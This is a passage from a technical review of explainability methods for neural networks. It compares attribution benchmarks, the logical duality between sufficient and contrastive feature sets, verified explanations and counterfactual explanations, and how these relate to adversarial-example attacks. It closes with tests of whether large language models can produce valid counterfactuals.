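| Adversarial Gradient Integration | 0.561 | 0.463 | 0.404 | 0.572 | 0.384 |
| MFABA | – | 0.541 | 0.323 | 0.539 | – |
| AttEXplore | – | – | 0.443 | 0.619 | 0.532 |
| Local Attribution | – | – | 0.544 | 0.646 | – |
| FAMPE, one α per network | – | – | – | – | 0.531 |

The same method on the same network can score very differently in different papers. The plain saliency map scores 0.279 in *MFABA*, far below MFABA's 0.541, but in *ABE* it scores 0.533, almost level with MFABA. Yavari and colleagues point out that nobody has standardised the images, the blank starting picture, the number of steps or the preprocessing. The Local Attribution paper found another cause in the published code of several earlier methods, which ranked the red, green and blue values separately instead of together. Scores can therefore be compared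 within a column but not between columns.

Even within a column, the more elaborate methods don't always score best. In *ABE*, Grad-CAM has the highest insertion scores for ResNet-50 and MaxViT-T, though it doesn't satisfy the axioms. On film reviews, with one text classifier, integrated gradients nearly matched AttEXplore on insertion (0.907 against 0.910) and did much better on deletion (0.095 against 0.478, where lower is better).

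Deletion results often favour the older methods on images too. Adversarial Gradient Integration did worse than integrated gradients in Pan and colleagues' tests, and MFABA had the worst deletion score of any method in its paper on all three networks. But Yavari and colleagues found that AttEXplore did better than integrated gradients on Inception-v3, scoring 0.103 against 0.165.

Researchers in this field mostly discount the deletion test. Blanking out pixels produces pictures unlike those in the training data, so the network may change its answer because the damage works like an attack rather than because the pixels carried evidence for the class. A ranking could then score well by finding the places where the network is fragile, which is a serious worry for methods that get their rankings from attacks. The insertion test is arguably harder to pass this way, since the chosen pixels have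 to bring the class back and not merely disrupt it, but a half-restored picture is just as unlike the training data as a half-deleted one. Local Attribution objects to unrealistic inputs, yet it relies most on the insertion test, which uses them.

Yavari and colleagues tested whether FAMPE's gains in insertion also appeared in comparisons with boxes drawn around the objects, a check that doesn't depend on the network's response to damaged pictures. With one α per network, FAMPE's insertion score averaged 0.425 over five networks, compared with 0.403 for AttEXplore, but they chose each α by its insertion score on the same 1,000 images. Choosing α separately for each picture, by a shortened insertion test, raised the average to 0.460 and improved the score on every network.

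Choosing α for each picture, however, significantly improved the match with the boxes in only three of ten comparisons and significantly worsened it in one. With one α per network, the brightest point on Inception-v3 fell inside a box for 87.2% of pictures, against 89.4% for AttEXplore. Yavari and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the insertion test wrong, because a network may use the background, and a faithful map would then highlight pixels outside the box. They recommend that anyone who tunes an attribution method on insertion scores also validate it with an independent measure.

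## Feature sets that fix a decision and feature sets that change it

The results of insertion and deletion tests depend on what the tester substitutes for the missing features. Researchers with a background in formal logic avoid this choice by considering every possible replacement. Their definitions lead to a theorem that links explanations to adversarial examples without approximation.

A sufficient feature set explains why the model made its decision. If these features keep their present values, the decision stays the same whatever the other features do. A contrastive feature set explains why the model did not make a different decision, because changing only these features can change the decision. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that removing any one feature would make the set lose its defining property. The logic literature calls them abductive and contrastive explanations, respectively.

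Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2021), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, illustrate both with a short list of rules. There are five features, each with the value 0, 1 or 2, and the classifier applies the first rule that fits:

1. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, return "minus".
2. Otherwise, if x3 is not 1, return "plus".
3. Otherwise, return "minus".

The input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) gets "minus" from rule 1. Holding x1 and x2 at 1 keeps that rule in force, so {1, 2} is sufficient. Holding x3 at 1 prevents rule 2 from ever applying, so {3} is also sufficient. Getting "plus" requires changing x1 or x2 to disable rule 1, and also changing x3, so the contrastive sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Features 4 and 5 appear in no set of either kind.

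The set {1, 2} is minimal even though {3} has fewer features, so a minimal set need not be the smallest. Reading off the rule that fired gives an incomplete explanation, because rule 1 doesn't mention x3, which alone guarantees the decision.

### Why each kind of set determines the other

A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets {1, 3} and {2, 3} are {3}, since 3 is in both, and {1, 2}, which has one member from each. These are the sufficient sets. Conversely, the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets are the contrastive sets. This relationship holds for every classifier and every input.

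1. A set that guarantees the decision shares a feature with every contrastive set. If it shared none with some contrastive set, someone could change the decision by changing only that contrastive set, while every feature in the guaranteeing set kept its value. That contradicts the guarantee.
2. A set H that hits every contrastive set guarantees the decision. Suppose it did not. Then some input agrees with the original on all of H but gets a different decision. The features on which the two inputs differ lie outside H and are enough to change the decision, so they include a contrastive set. H misses that set, although it was supposed to hit them all.
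3. The sets that guarantee the decision are therefore the same as the sets that hit every contrastive set. The minimal ones must also be the same, so the sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets.

The converse works the same way. A set that can change the decision hits every sufficient set, by the argument in step 1. Suppose that a set K hits every sufficient set but cannot change the decision. Then fixing the features outside K guarantees the decision, so those features include a sufficient set that K does not hit, which is a contradiction.

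Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues trace this duality to Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis. In that theory, a conflict is a set of parts that cannot all be working, and a diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would explain the device's behavior. The diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

Because of this duality, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. If a sufficient set still shared a feature with every contrastive set after one of its features was removed, it would not be minimal. An auditor checking whether an applicant's ethnicity can play any part in a decision therefore has to search only one kind of set. Other researchers have used the duality to prove that a computer can answer this question in polynomial time for decision trees.

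The duality also gives a way to list all the sets. The procedure repeatedly proposes a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets found so far and checks whether it guarantees the decision. On the rule list, it could run as follows:

1. With no contrastive sets known, the proposal is the empty set. Holding nothing doesn't guarantee "minus", so the procedure looks for a contrastive set. It starts with every feature free and holds one after another for as long as "plus" stays possible. It can hold x1, but then not x2 or x3, and it can hold x4 and x5. This leaves {2, 3}.
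2. The next proposal is {2}, which hits {2, 3}. Holding x2 alone is not enough either, and a search with x2 held finds {1, 3}.
3. The set {3} hits both known contrastive sets and guarantees the decision, so it is a sufficient set.
4. The set {1, 2} also hits both and guarantees the decision.
5. No other minimal hitting set is left, so both lists are complete.

### Explanations that don't refer to an input

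Two years earlier, *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) had proved a related result that doesn't start from any particular input. Its "absolute explanation" is a minimal set of feature values that forces a given decision on every input with those values. A "counterexample" is a minimal set of values that forces a different decision.

Their example is a classifier that decides whether a customer should wait for a restaurant table. There are two explanations for "wait":

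- the restaurant has some patrons (as opposed to none or a full house), and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes;
- it is the weekend, the restaurant is not in the top price band, and the estimated wait is at most 60 minutes.

There are three counterexamples:

- the estimated wait is over 60 minutes;
- it is not the weekend, and the number of patrons is not "some";
- the number of patrons is not "some", and the restaurant is in the top price band.

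Each explanation conflicts with each counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise an input could match both, and the classifier would have to return two different decisions for it. The 2019 paper calls this conflict "breaking". For a single input, the corresponding relation is sharing a feature. To get an adversarial example for a particular customer, one takes the counterexample closest to that customer's feature values, changes the customer's values to match it and leaves all other features unchanged.

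Ignatiev and colleagues used the same kind of enumeration as in the rule list, but with feature values instead of features. They acknowledge that checking a proposal and finding a smallest hitting set are both NP-hard, and that the number of explanations and counterexamples can grow exponentially with the number of features.

They tested the procedure on neural networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 5 and 6. To keep the number of explanations manageable, they made every pixel black or white and let only the pixels in a chosen patch vary. The patch had 20 pixels for a picture of a 5 and 7 for a picture of a 6. For each picture, the procedure found one explanation per pixel in the patch, consisting of that pixel alone. Each picture had only one counterexample, which gave every pixel in the patch the opposite value. The network classified the 5 as a 6 when the whole patch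 was white, and the 6 as a 5 when the whole patch was black.

This is the simplest case of the duality. If any one of 20 pixels is enough to keep the decision, an attacker has to change all 20. But the test reveals little about how useful such explanations are. The 20 explanations are equally good, so they give no reason to look at one pixel rather than another. The 7-pixel patch also has only 128 possible patterns, so running the network on each of them would have given the same answer.

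One reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, wrote that it was missing a "so what". Earlier experiments had already connected explanations and adversarial examples. The reviewer also called the digit test "toyish" but supported acceptance after reading the authors' reply. Another reviewer liked the idea but worried that the algorithm could need as many computations as there are possible inputs. Later work answered the first reviewer's "so what" by computing explanations with programs built to find adversarial examples.

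### Adding a limit on distance

The definitions so far let the free features take any value, whereas an adversarial example has to be close to the original input. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) considered only inputs within a distance ε of the original. A set of features is then sufficient if, with those features fixed, no change of size ε or less to the others changes the decision. It is contrastive if a change of that size to the features in the set can change the decision. The proof of the duality still works because each step can be limited to inputs within that distance.

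In the running example, f(x) = 4·x1 − 3·x2 + 0·x3, the boundary is a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from (1, 1, 1). If only x1 can change, the smallest edit that reaches the boundary is 0.25, and if only x2 can change, it is 0.33. The sets therefore depend on the limit:

| Euclidean limit | Contrastive sets | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | None | The empty set |
| 0.22 | {1, 2} | {1} and {2} |
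| 0.3 | {1} | {1} |
| 0.4 | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |

When the limit on the attacker's changes is 0.22, the attacker has to change both features, so keeping either one fixed is enough to stop the attack. If the limit is 0.4, the attacker can succeed by changing either feature alone, so the defender has to keep both fixed. Because the features that must be fixed depend on the limit, an explanation of this kind means little unless it includes the limit.

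The number of sufficient sets here falls from two to one as the limit grows from 0.22 to 0.3, although Huang and Marques-Silva remark that a larger limit never reduces it. They do prove that any set that can change the decision, minimal or not, can still change it under a larger limit.

Their algorithm needs a robustness checker, a program that decides whether an adversarial example exists within the limit while certain features are held. It starts with every feature held and goes through them one at a time:

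1. Free the next feature.
2. Ask the checker whether an adversarial example now exists.
3. If one exists, hold the feature again. If not, leave it free.

The algorithm makes one query per feature, and the features still held at the end form a sufficient set. With a limit of 0.22, it frees x1 first, and the checker finds no input that changes the decision because x1 would have to move by 0.25. With x2 also free, the boundary is within 0.2, so the algorithm holds x2. Freeing x3 makes no difference, and the result is {2}. If the algorithm starts with x2, the result is {1}.

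This works only if the features are freed one after another. At 0.22, x1 and x2 would each pass a separate check because either can be freed safely on its own, but freeing both could change the decision.

The checker must report only genuine adversarial examples and must find one whenever one exists. In practice, it sometimes runs out of time, and the algorithm then keeps the feature fixed, as if the checker had found an adversarial example. The final set still guarantees the decision, but it may contain unnecessary features.

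Huang and Marques-Silva tested this on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). Earlier logic-based methods had handled only about 20 ReLUs. Each explanation needed only five queries, one per input, while a photograph would need thousands. *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) identifies these queries as a major bottleneck, because each can take a long time and must wait for the previous answer.

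### Robustness-S

A sufficient set either guarantees the decision within the limit or it doesn't. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, had earlier proposed a graded measure. For any set S of features, Robustness-S is the size of the smallest edit to those features alone that changes the decision:

Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖, where x + δ gets a different decision and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S.

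In the running example, Robustness-S is 0.25 for {1}, 0.33 for {2} and 0.2 for {1, 2}. It is infinite for {3}, because no change to x3 can alter the decision. The whole table above follows from these values. A set can change the decision within the limit if its Robustness-S is at most ε, and holding a set fixed guarantees the decision if the Robustness-S of the set of all other features is greater than ε.

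Hsieh and colleagues use this to judge any explanation that ranks features. If the ranking is good, a small edit to the top-ranked features should change the decision, so their Robustness-S should be low. Even a large edit to the remaining features should leave the decision unchanged, so the Robustness-S of those features should be high. The tester varies the number of top-ranked features, plots both measures against that number and computes the area under each curve. Unlike the insertion and deletion tests, this method doesn't require the tester to choose how to blank out a pixel.

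One can also search for features that score well on these measures. The simplest method is a greedy search, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the chosen measure. This can miss features that matter only in combination. In the rule list, no single feature can change the decision, so a greedy search for a set that changes it has no basis for choosing the first feature.

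Greedy-AS, the version Hsieh and colleagues prefer, instead estimates how much a feature contributes when it joins a random selection of the features not yet chosen. It does this by fitting a linear regression to the results for many random selections. Suppose each selection in the rule list scores 1 if it can change the decision and 0 if it can't. The average contribution is then 3/4 for x3, 1/4 each for x1 and x2, and 0 for x4 and x5, so Greedy-AS would pick x3 first. This average contribution is called the Banzhaf value, and it is also used to measure the power of voters in a committee.

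The table shows results for Euclidean edits, averaged over 100 examples from each dataset. Each number is an area under a curve.

| Ranking | Digits, top features edited (lower is better) | Digits, other features edited (higher is better) | ImageNet, top features edited | ImageNet, other features edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| Plain gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
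| Integrated gradients | 92.0 | 86.0 | 46.3 | 26.0 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Random order | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |

Greedy-AS was designed to do well on these measures, so its lead is unsurprising. The good result for the plain gradient is more interesting. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that it benefits from not using a baseline, but the first-order formula suggests another reason. For a linear score, the smallest Euclidean edit to the features in S has the size

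f(x) / √(sum of gᵢ² over the features in S).

The best features are therefore those with the largest gradient entries, so the simplest saliency map ranks features perfectly on both measures. Greedy-AS can improve on the gradient only because deep networks are not linear.

Greedy-AS also had the best insertion and deletion scores in all of the paper's comparisons except deletion on ImageNet, where SHAP did better. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's ranking only found places where the network is fragile. The same could be true of Greedy-AS, which they defend partly with pictures in which it highlights the animal. Greedy-AS did less well in later tests on other networks, as the comparison with verified methods shows.

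The measure can also be restricted to one alternative class. For a picture of a 7, the features that separated it from a 9 were at the upper left, where extra strokes would close the loop. The features that separated it from a 2 were at the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete the digit.

### What an attack can't prove

Computing Robustness-S exactly is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent, resetting the features outside S after every step. If the attack succeeds with an edit of size 0.3, then 0.3 is an upper bound on the true value, though a better attack might need only 0.1. If the attack fails, it gives no bound, since it may have missed an adversarial example.

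This matters more for sufficient sets than for contrastive ones. One successful attack proves that changing a set of features can change the decision. Proving that a set guarantees the decision when held fixed requires ruling out every edit to the other features, and failed attacks can't do that, however many there are.

Verification methods provide such proofs by calculating limits on the network's scores over a whole region of inputs. Suppose each feature in the running example can move by up to 0.1 from (1, 1, 1). Then 4·x1 is at least 3.6 and 3·x2 is at most 3.3, so the score is at least 3.6 − 3.3 = 0.3 and the decision is "yes" throughout the region.

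In a deep network, the calculation passes such ranges from layer to layer, and they tend to become too wide. For example, if two units both copy x1, their difference is always zero, but a method that stores only each unit's range, 0.9 to 1.1, will compute a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. More precise methods bound each unit by linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the relationships between units. When the ranges are too wide, the method can fail to prove a guarantee that is true, though any guarantee it does prove still holds.

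Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, turn these bounds into an attribution method called EVA. EVA computes an upper limit on how far any other class's score could exceed the predicted class's score within the region. Then it holds a group of pixels fixed and computes the limit again. The group's importance is how much the limit falls.

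If "no" in the running example is a rival with a constant score of 0, and every feature can move by up to 0.2, the "yes" score can fall by 0.8 through x1 and 0.6 through x2. That takes it from 1 to −0.4, so the rival can lead by at most 0.4. Holding x1 fixed lowers this limit by 0.8, holding x2 fixed lowers it by 0.6, and holding x3 fixed leaves it unchanged. These reductions are the EVA importances (0.8, 0.6, 0), which equal the saliency map (4, 3, 0) multiplied by 0.2. For a linear model, EVA thus gives the same relative importances as the gradient.

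The guarantee covers the region but not the importances. Each importance is the difference between two upper bounds, so it can be too large or too small if one bound is looser than the other. Tighter bounds raised EVA's insertion score on handwritten digits from 0.588 with simple ranges to 0.736 with the tightest combination of methods.

Fel and colleagues also compared EVA with Greedy-AS, which can need over 50,000 attacks for one explanation. For 500 digits, EVA took 1.29 seconds and Greedy-AS took 335 seconds. Greedy-AS had the better Robustness-S for the top-ranked features (0.061 against 0.069, where lower is better). But Fel and colleagues point out that this test favours Greedy-AS, because it estimates Robustness-S with the same attack that Greedy-AS uses to choose features. Greedy-AS had the worst insertion and deletion scores of the nine methods tested on digits.

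EVA's guarantee does not hold for ImageNet. Fel and colleagues estimated the range of each unit in a late layer by running the network on randomly altered copies of the picture, and applied verified bounds only from that layer to the output. Random sampling can miss extreme values, so an adversarial example could produce unit values outside the estimated ranges.

### How large a network can be

Verification is NP-complete for the usual networks, and finding a minimal sufficient set takes many verification queries, so researchers have tried to make each query easier or to use fewer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses a reduced version of the network, built so that any set sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. Such a set may be larger than necessary, so the method gradually restores detail to the network until the set is minimal for the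 original too.

The method in *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. It computes the most that each feature could reduce the predicted class's lead, and frees features only while the total stays within that lead. In the running example with changes of up to 0.2, the lead is 1, and x1, x2 and x3 could reduce it by at most 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The method starts with the smallest reduction and frees x3, then x2. Freeing x1 as well would bring the total to 1.4, so the set it holds fixed is {1}.

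The FAME paper applies its method to a small residual network for 32 × 32 colour photos, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. An exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per picture and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving more than half of the picture in the explanation. A final pass over individual pixels should only free more, but the paper reports a lower average, 241, for the complete procedure.

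Another way to save effort is to check only the mistake that matters most. For a self-driving car, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-passing sign. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) rank features by how strongly they affect the choice between the correct class and one chosen wrong class. A binary search then finds how many of the top-ranked features can change together without the wrong class overtaking the correct one. The result is an "even if" explanation: even if these pixels change by ε, the network won't score the 60 km/h sign above the stop sign. It could still score a third sign higher, because the proof covers only the chosen pair.

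*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the largest networks in this line of work, with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units. One network for handwritten digits had about 230,000 ReLUs. For a picture from its test set, the ordinary method returned a set that covered much of the image, mostly because the checker ran out of time on many pixels and the method then kept them in the set.

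De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the pixels into three groups. Invariant pixels can all change together without affecting the decision. Counterfactual pixels are those for which the checker found a decision-changing edit. The rest are unknown. The method leaves unknown pixels free in later queries, which makes decision-changing edits easier to find. In the digit picture, the counterfactual pixels covered a small area and suggested a recognisable change to the digit.

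Fixing both the counterfactual and unknown pixels still guarantees the decision, though some of the unknown ones may be unnecessary. These large networks had also been trained to be easy to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size could be much harder to explain. Proving that a sufficient set is minimal is still infeasible, even for these networks.

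## Minimal edits as counterfactual explanations

A contrastive feature set lists features whose change can alter a decision, but an applicant refused a loan also needs to know how much to change them, which a counterfactual explanation specifies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to people affected by automated decisions, because the recipient doesn't have to understand how the model works. They also pointed out that security researchers already knew how to compute them, since DeepFool's smallest decision-changing edit is "a counterfactual by a different name".

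### One objective for explanations and attacks

Wachter and his co-authors look for the new input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − s)² + d(x, x′),

where s is the score the person wants. The attack that Carlini and Wagner describe in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* minimises

c·ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′),

with every pixel kept between 0 and 1. In both, d measures how far x′ is from the original input, and the first term adds pressure to change the decision. The weights λ and c set the balance between the two. If the weight is too small, the cheapest option is to stay near the original input and keep the old decision. If it is too large, the search heads for the other side of the boundary with little regard for distance.

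The two pressure terms differ in how they penalise overshooting. The squared gap penalises a score that overshoots the target as much as one that falls short. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ measures how far the strongest other class leads the class the attacker wants, and it is zero once the wanted class is ahead. They chose it after comparing seven candidates, and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The usual training loss did badly because its gradient grows from about 2⁻²⁰ at the original picture to about 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A weight large enough to start the search is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary.

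The methods also set the weight differently. Wachter and his co-authors raise λ until the score is close enough to the target. In one of their examples, the target risk score is 0.5 and the counterfactuals have a score of 0.51. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that changes the decision.

### The linear case

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when the two kinds of method give the same answer. They put the weight on the distance instead of the score, so for an edit δ the counterfactual objective becomes

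(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖².

A low λ here has the same effect as a high λ in the original version. Suppose the score is linear with weight vector w, and let m = s − f(x) be the gap between the target score s and the current score f(x). The best edit can then be derived in three steps.

1. The edit changes the score by w·δ, so the first term is (w·δ − m)².
2. As with the Euclidean attack, the best edit lies along the gradient, which is w here, so δ = t·w for some number t.
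3. The objective is now (t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖². Setting its derivative with respect to t to zero gives t = m/(λ + ‖w‖²).

The edit is therefore

δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²),

and it leaves a gap of λm/(λ + ‖w‖²) between the new score and the target.

In the running example, w is (4, −3, 0), ‖w‖² is 25 and the score at (1, 1, 1) is 1. With a target of 0, m is −1. If λ is 25, the edit covers half the distance to the boundary and leaves a score of 0.5. If λ is 1, the edit is about (−0.154, 0.115, 0) and leaves a score of about 0.038, so the decision is still "yes". The edit reaches the boundary only in the limit as λ goes to 0, where it equals DeepFool's step, (−0.16, 0.12, 0).

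Pawelczyk and colleagues instead give λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) as the value that reaches the boundary, because their appendix drops a factor of 1/λ. In the running example, their value is 25/24, which leaves a score of 0.04. Their conclusion that the methods coincide for suitable settings still holds.

Carlini and Wagner's pressure term doesn't need a limit. Suppose "no" has a constant score of 0, so that ℓ equals f while the decision is "yes". With squared distance, the best edit is −(c/2)·w until it reaches the boundary at c = 0.08. A larger c doesn't change the best edit, because going further adds distance without reducing the pressure term.

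All three methods therefore move a linear model's input along the same line and differ only in how far they move it. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived upper limits on this difference, which shrink as the original score gets closer to the target.

### How similar the edits are in practice

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on three datasets. Adult contains records of 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 defendants, and the model predicts whether to release them on bail. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. For people with an unfavourable prediction, the researchers computed edits that made it favourable, using Euclidean distance throughout.

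They also included two methods that search using a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic records. C-CHVAE is the counterfactual method, and the natural adversarial example (NAE) attack is its counterpart. For each pair of edits, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two edits rank the features in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The table shows the average correlations for neural networks.

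| Attack | Wachter's method, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Wachter's method, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

On COMPAS, the correlation is 0.93 to 0.97 for pairs in which both methods follow the gradient, 1.00 for the pair in which both use a generative model, and 0.65 to 0.71 for pairs with one method of each kind. The pattern is the same on German Credit, where the correlation is 0.99 between C-CHVAE and NAE and 0.72 between C-CHVAE and either gradient-based attack. Whether a method searches with a generative model therefore predicts its edits better than whether it was designed to explain or to attack.

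C-CHVAE and NAE match almost perfectly, in part because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both methods the same generative model. They proved that the two objectives are identical in that case if every feature is free to change. The gradient-based results are less trivial, since those methods have different pressure terms and stopping rules. Even for a linear model, where the derivation predicts a correlation of 1, they measured only 0.92 to 0.95 on the Adult dataset, presumably because of practical details such as limits on feature values.

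The comparison also treated all features as changeable, including age, race and sex. This made it fair to the attacks, but it removed much of what a counterfactual method adds when its purpose is advice. Take an applicant at (1, 2, 1) in the running example, where x1 is income and x2 is debt. The score is −2, and the smallest Euclidean edit that reaches the boundary raises income by 0.32 and lowers debt by 0.24. If the applicant's income can't change, debt has to fall by 0.67 instead. Other features can move in only one direction; age, for example, can only increase. Attackers also face constraints, but theirs depend on what they can falsify, and a person may be able to lie about their age. The experiments show that the search methods agree when neither kind of constraint is imposed.

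### Changing few features, by sensible amounts

An edit that nudges every entry in a loan application is hard to read and harder to act on. Wachter and his co-authors therefore suggested a distance that favours changes to few features:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median. Dividing by it makes a change of a given size count less in features that vary a lot between people.

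For a linear score, the smallest weighted edit changes only one feature, as it does under the plain sum of changes, but that feature is now the one with the largest product |gₖ|·MADₖ. In the running example at (1, 1, 1), this is x1 if both features vary equally. If x2 varies twice as much as x1, the products are 4 for x1 and 6 for x2, so the smallest weighted edit raises x2 by a third instead, although the model and its gradient are the same.

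Their test on law students shows the effect of less suitable distances. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and the score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The dataset codes white students as 0 and black students as 1. One black student had a predicted grade of −0.77, where 0 is average, and the researchers computed the edit that would raise the prediction to 0.

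| Distance | Grade average | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original record) | 3.3 | 28.0 | 1 |
| Squared Euclidean | 3.5 | 28.1 | −0.3 |
| Squared Euclidean, race restricted to 0 or 1 | 5.3 | 28.9 | 0 |
| Squared Euclidean adjusted for spread, race restricted | 3.4 | 33.4 | 0 |
| Sum of changes divided by MAD, race restricted | 3.3 | 33.5 | 0 |

The second row sets race to a meaningless value. Attacks on images avoid such values by capping each pixel, but a cap would still allow a race of 0.3. Wachter et al. ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then kept the closer result. This produced a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, because unweighted Euclidean distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equally large. The last row avoids both problems and keeps the original grade average, so the explanation fits in a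 sentence: if the student were white and had an LSAT score of 33.5, the prediction would be average.

The formula can fail for yes-or-no features. If more than half of the people share one value, the median absolute deviation is zero, and calculating the distance requires dividing by zero.

A counterfactual that changes race is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the prediction is independent of race, since the edits for white students left race unchanged even though they came from the same network. Wachter et al. recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which one can get by starting the search from different random points. Having several also helps a person whose nearest counterfactual changes something they can't alter.

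They acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, even though a person who gets more education also gets older. They argue that this is acceptable for people checking their records for mistakes, since a wrong entry for debt needn't come with a wrong entry for income. The argument is weaker when the explanation is used as advice, because changing one feature often changes others.

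### Searching among realistic inputs

A generative model can account for features that move together. C-CHVAE uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a record into a short code and a decoder turns the code back into a record. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the original record.
2. Sample codes within a small distance of the original code and decode them.
3. Run the classifier on the decoded records. If none gets the other decision, increase the distance and try again.

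The method minimises the change in the code, not in the record, and it can hold protected features such as race fixed.

Suppose that in the running example debt always equals income among real applicants, and that the decoder turns a code z into the record (z, z, 1). The score is then 4z − 3z = z. From (1, 1, 1), the code has to fall from 1 to 0 to reach the boundary, so the edit is (−1, −1, 0), with a Euclidean length of 1.41. This realistic edit is seven times as long as DeepFool's, which has a length of 0.2 and raises debt. The realistic edit lowers debt, even though that by itself would help the applicant, only because the decoder ties debt to income. Such an edit reflects the generative model as well as the classifier, which may be why the mixed pairs in the table agree less.

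Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactuals for photographs would not be reliable until researchers could better describe what real images look like. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures and can generate new ones by doing so repeatedly, now provide such a description. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues used one in 2022 to produce counterfactual images. Their method adds noise to the original picture and then removes it step by step, at each step pushing the picture towards the new class and pulling it back towards the original. This push and pull correspond to the pressure and closeness terms of the shared objective, while the diffusion model keeps the result realistic. Because an ordinary classifier's gradient tends to produce changes without visible meaning, they also use the gradient of a second, robustly trained classifier, so the resulting picture depends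 on both classifiers.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie stayed closer to an ordinary attack in 2023. They place a diffusion model in front of the classifier, which adds noise to each attacked picture and then removes it. This filters out the faint patterns that attacks usually rely on, so only changes that survive the filter can work, such as a smile. A second stage restores the original picture wherever the attack changed it little.

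### Fluent edits to text

MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters published in 2021, does something similar for text. It first trains an editor, a language model that fills in blanks, on texts with some words removed and the class label placed in front. To explain a decision, MiCE blanks out the words where the classifier's gradient is largest and puts the desired label in front, and the editor fills in the blanks. MiCE searches for the smallest share of words it can blank out this way and still change the classifier's decision.

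Like HotFlip, MiCE uses a gradient-based saliency map to decide where to edit. HotFlip also uses the gradient to choose the replacement, while MiCE generates it with an editor model that has learned to produce fluent text. The attack TextFooler requires replacements to be synonyms so that a reader would still give the text its old label. MiCE doesn't, so it may turn "a dull film" into "a gripping film", which changes the label a reader would give as well as the model's prediction.

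### Language models that edit their own inputs

Users can also ask a large language model for a counterfactual directly. To test this, researchers record the model's prediction for an input, ask the model to edit the input so that the prediction would change, and submit the edited version as a new input. They call the counterfactual valid if the model then makes the intended prediction.

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. Nearly all the models could produce edits, but the share of valid edits varied greatly between tasks. On school mathematics, it was below 10% for most models. In one example, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed a starting weight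 of 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. It then answered the revised problem with 26.

The result also depends on whether the earlier exchange is still in the model's context. For one large Llama model on census records, validity was 67% in a fresh conversation and 99% when the request for the edit was still in context. A fresh conversation is the better test, because otherwise the model can repeat the target answer from the request.

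Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their figures for the two decision-making datasets mostly show the opposite. Validity rose with size in the Llama family, from 33% to 90% on one dataset and from 6% to 67% on the other. It also rose with size for Gemma but fell for Mistral.

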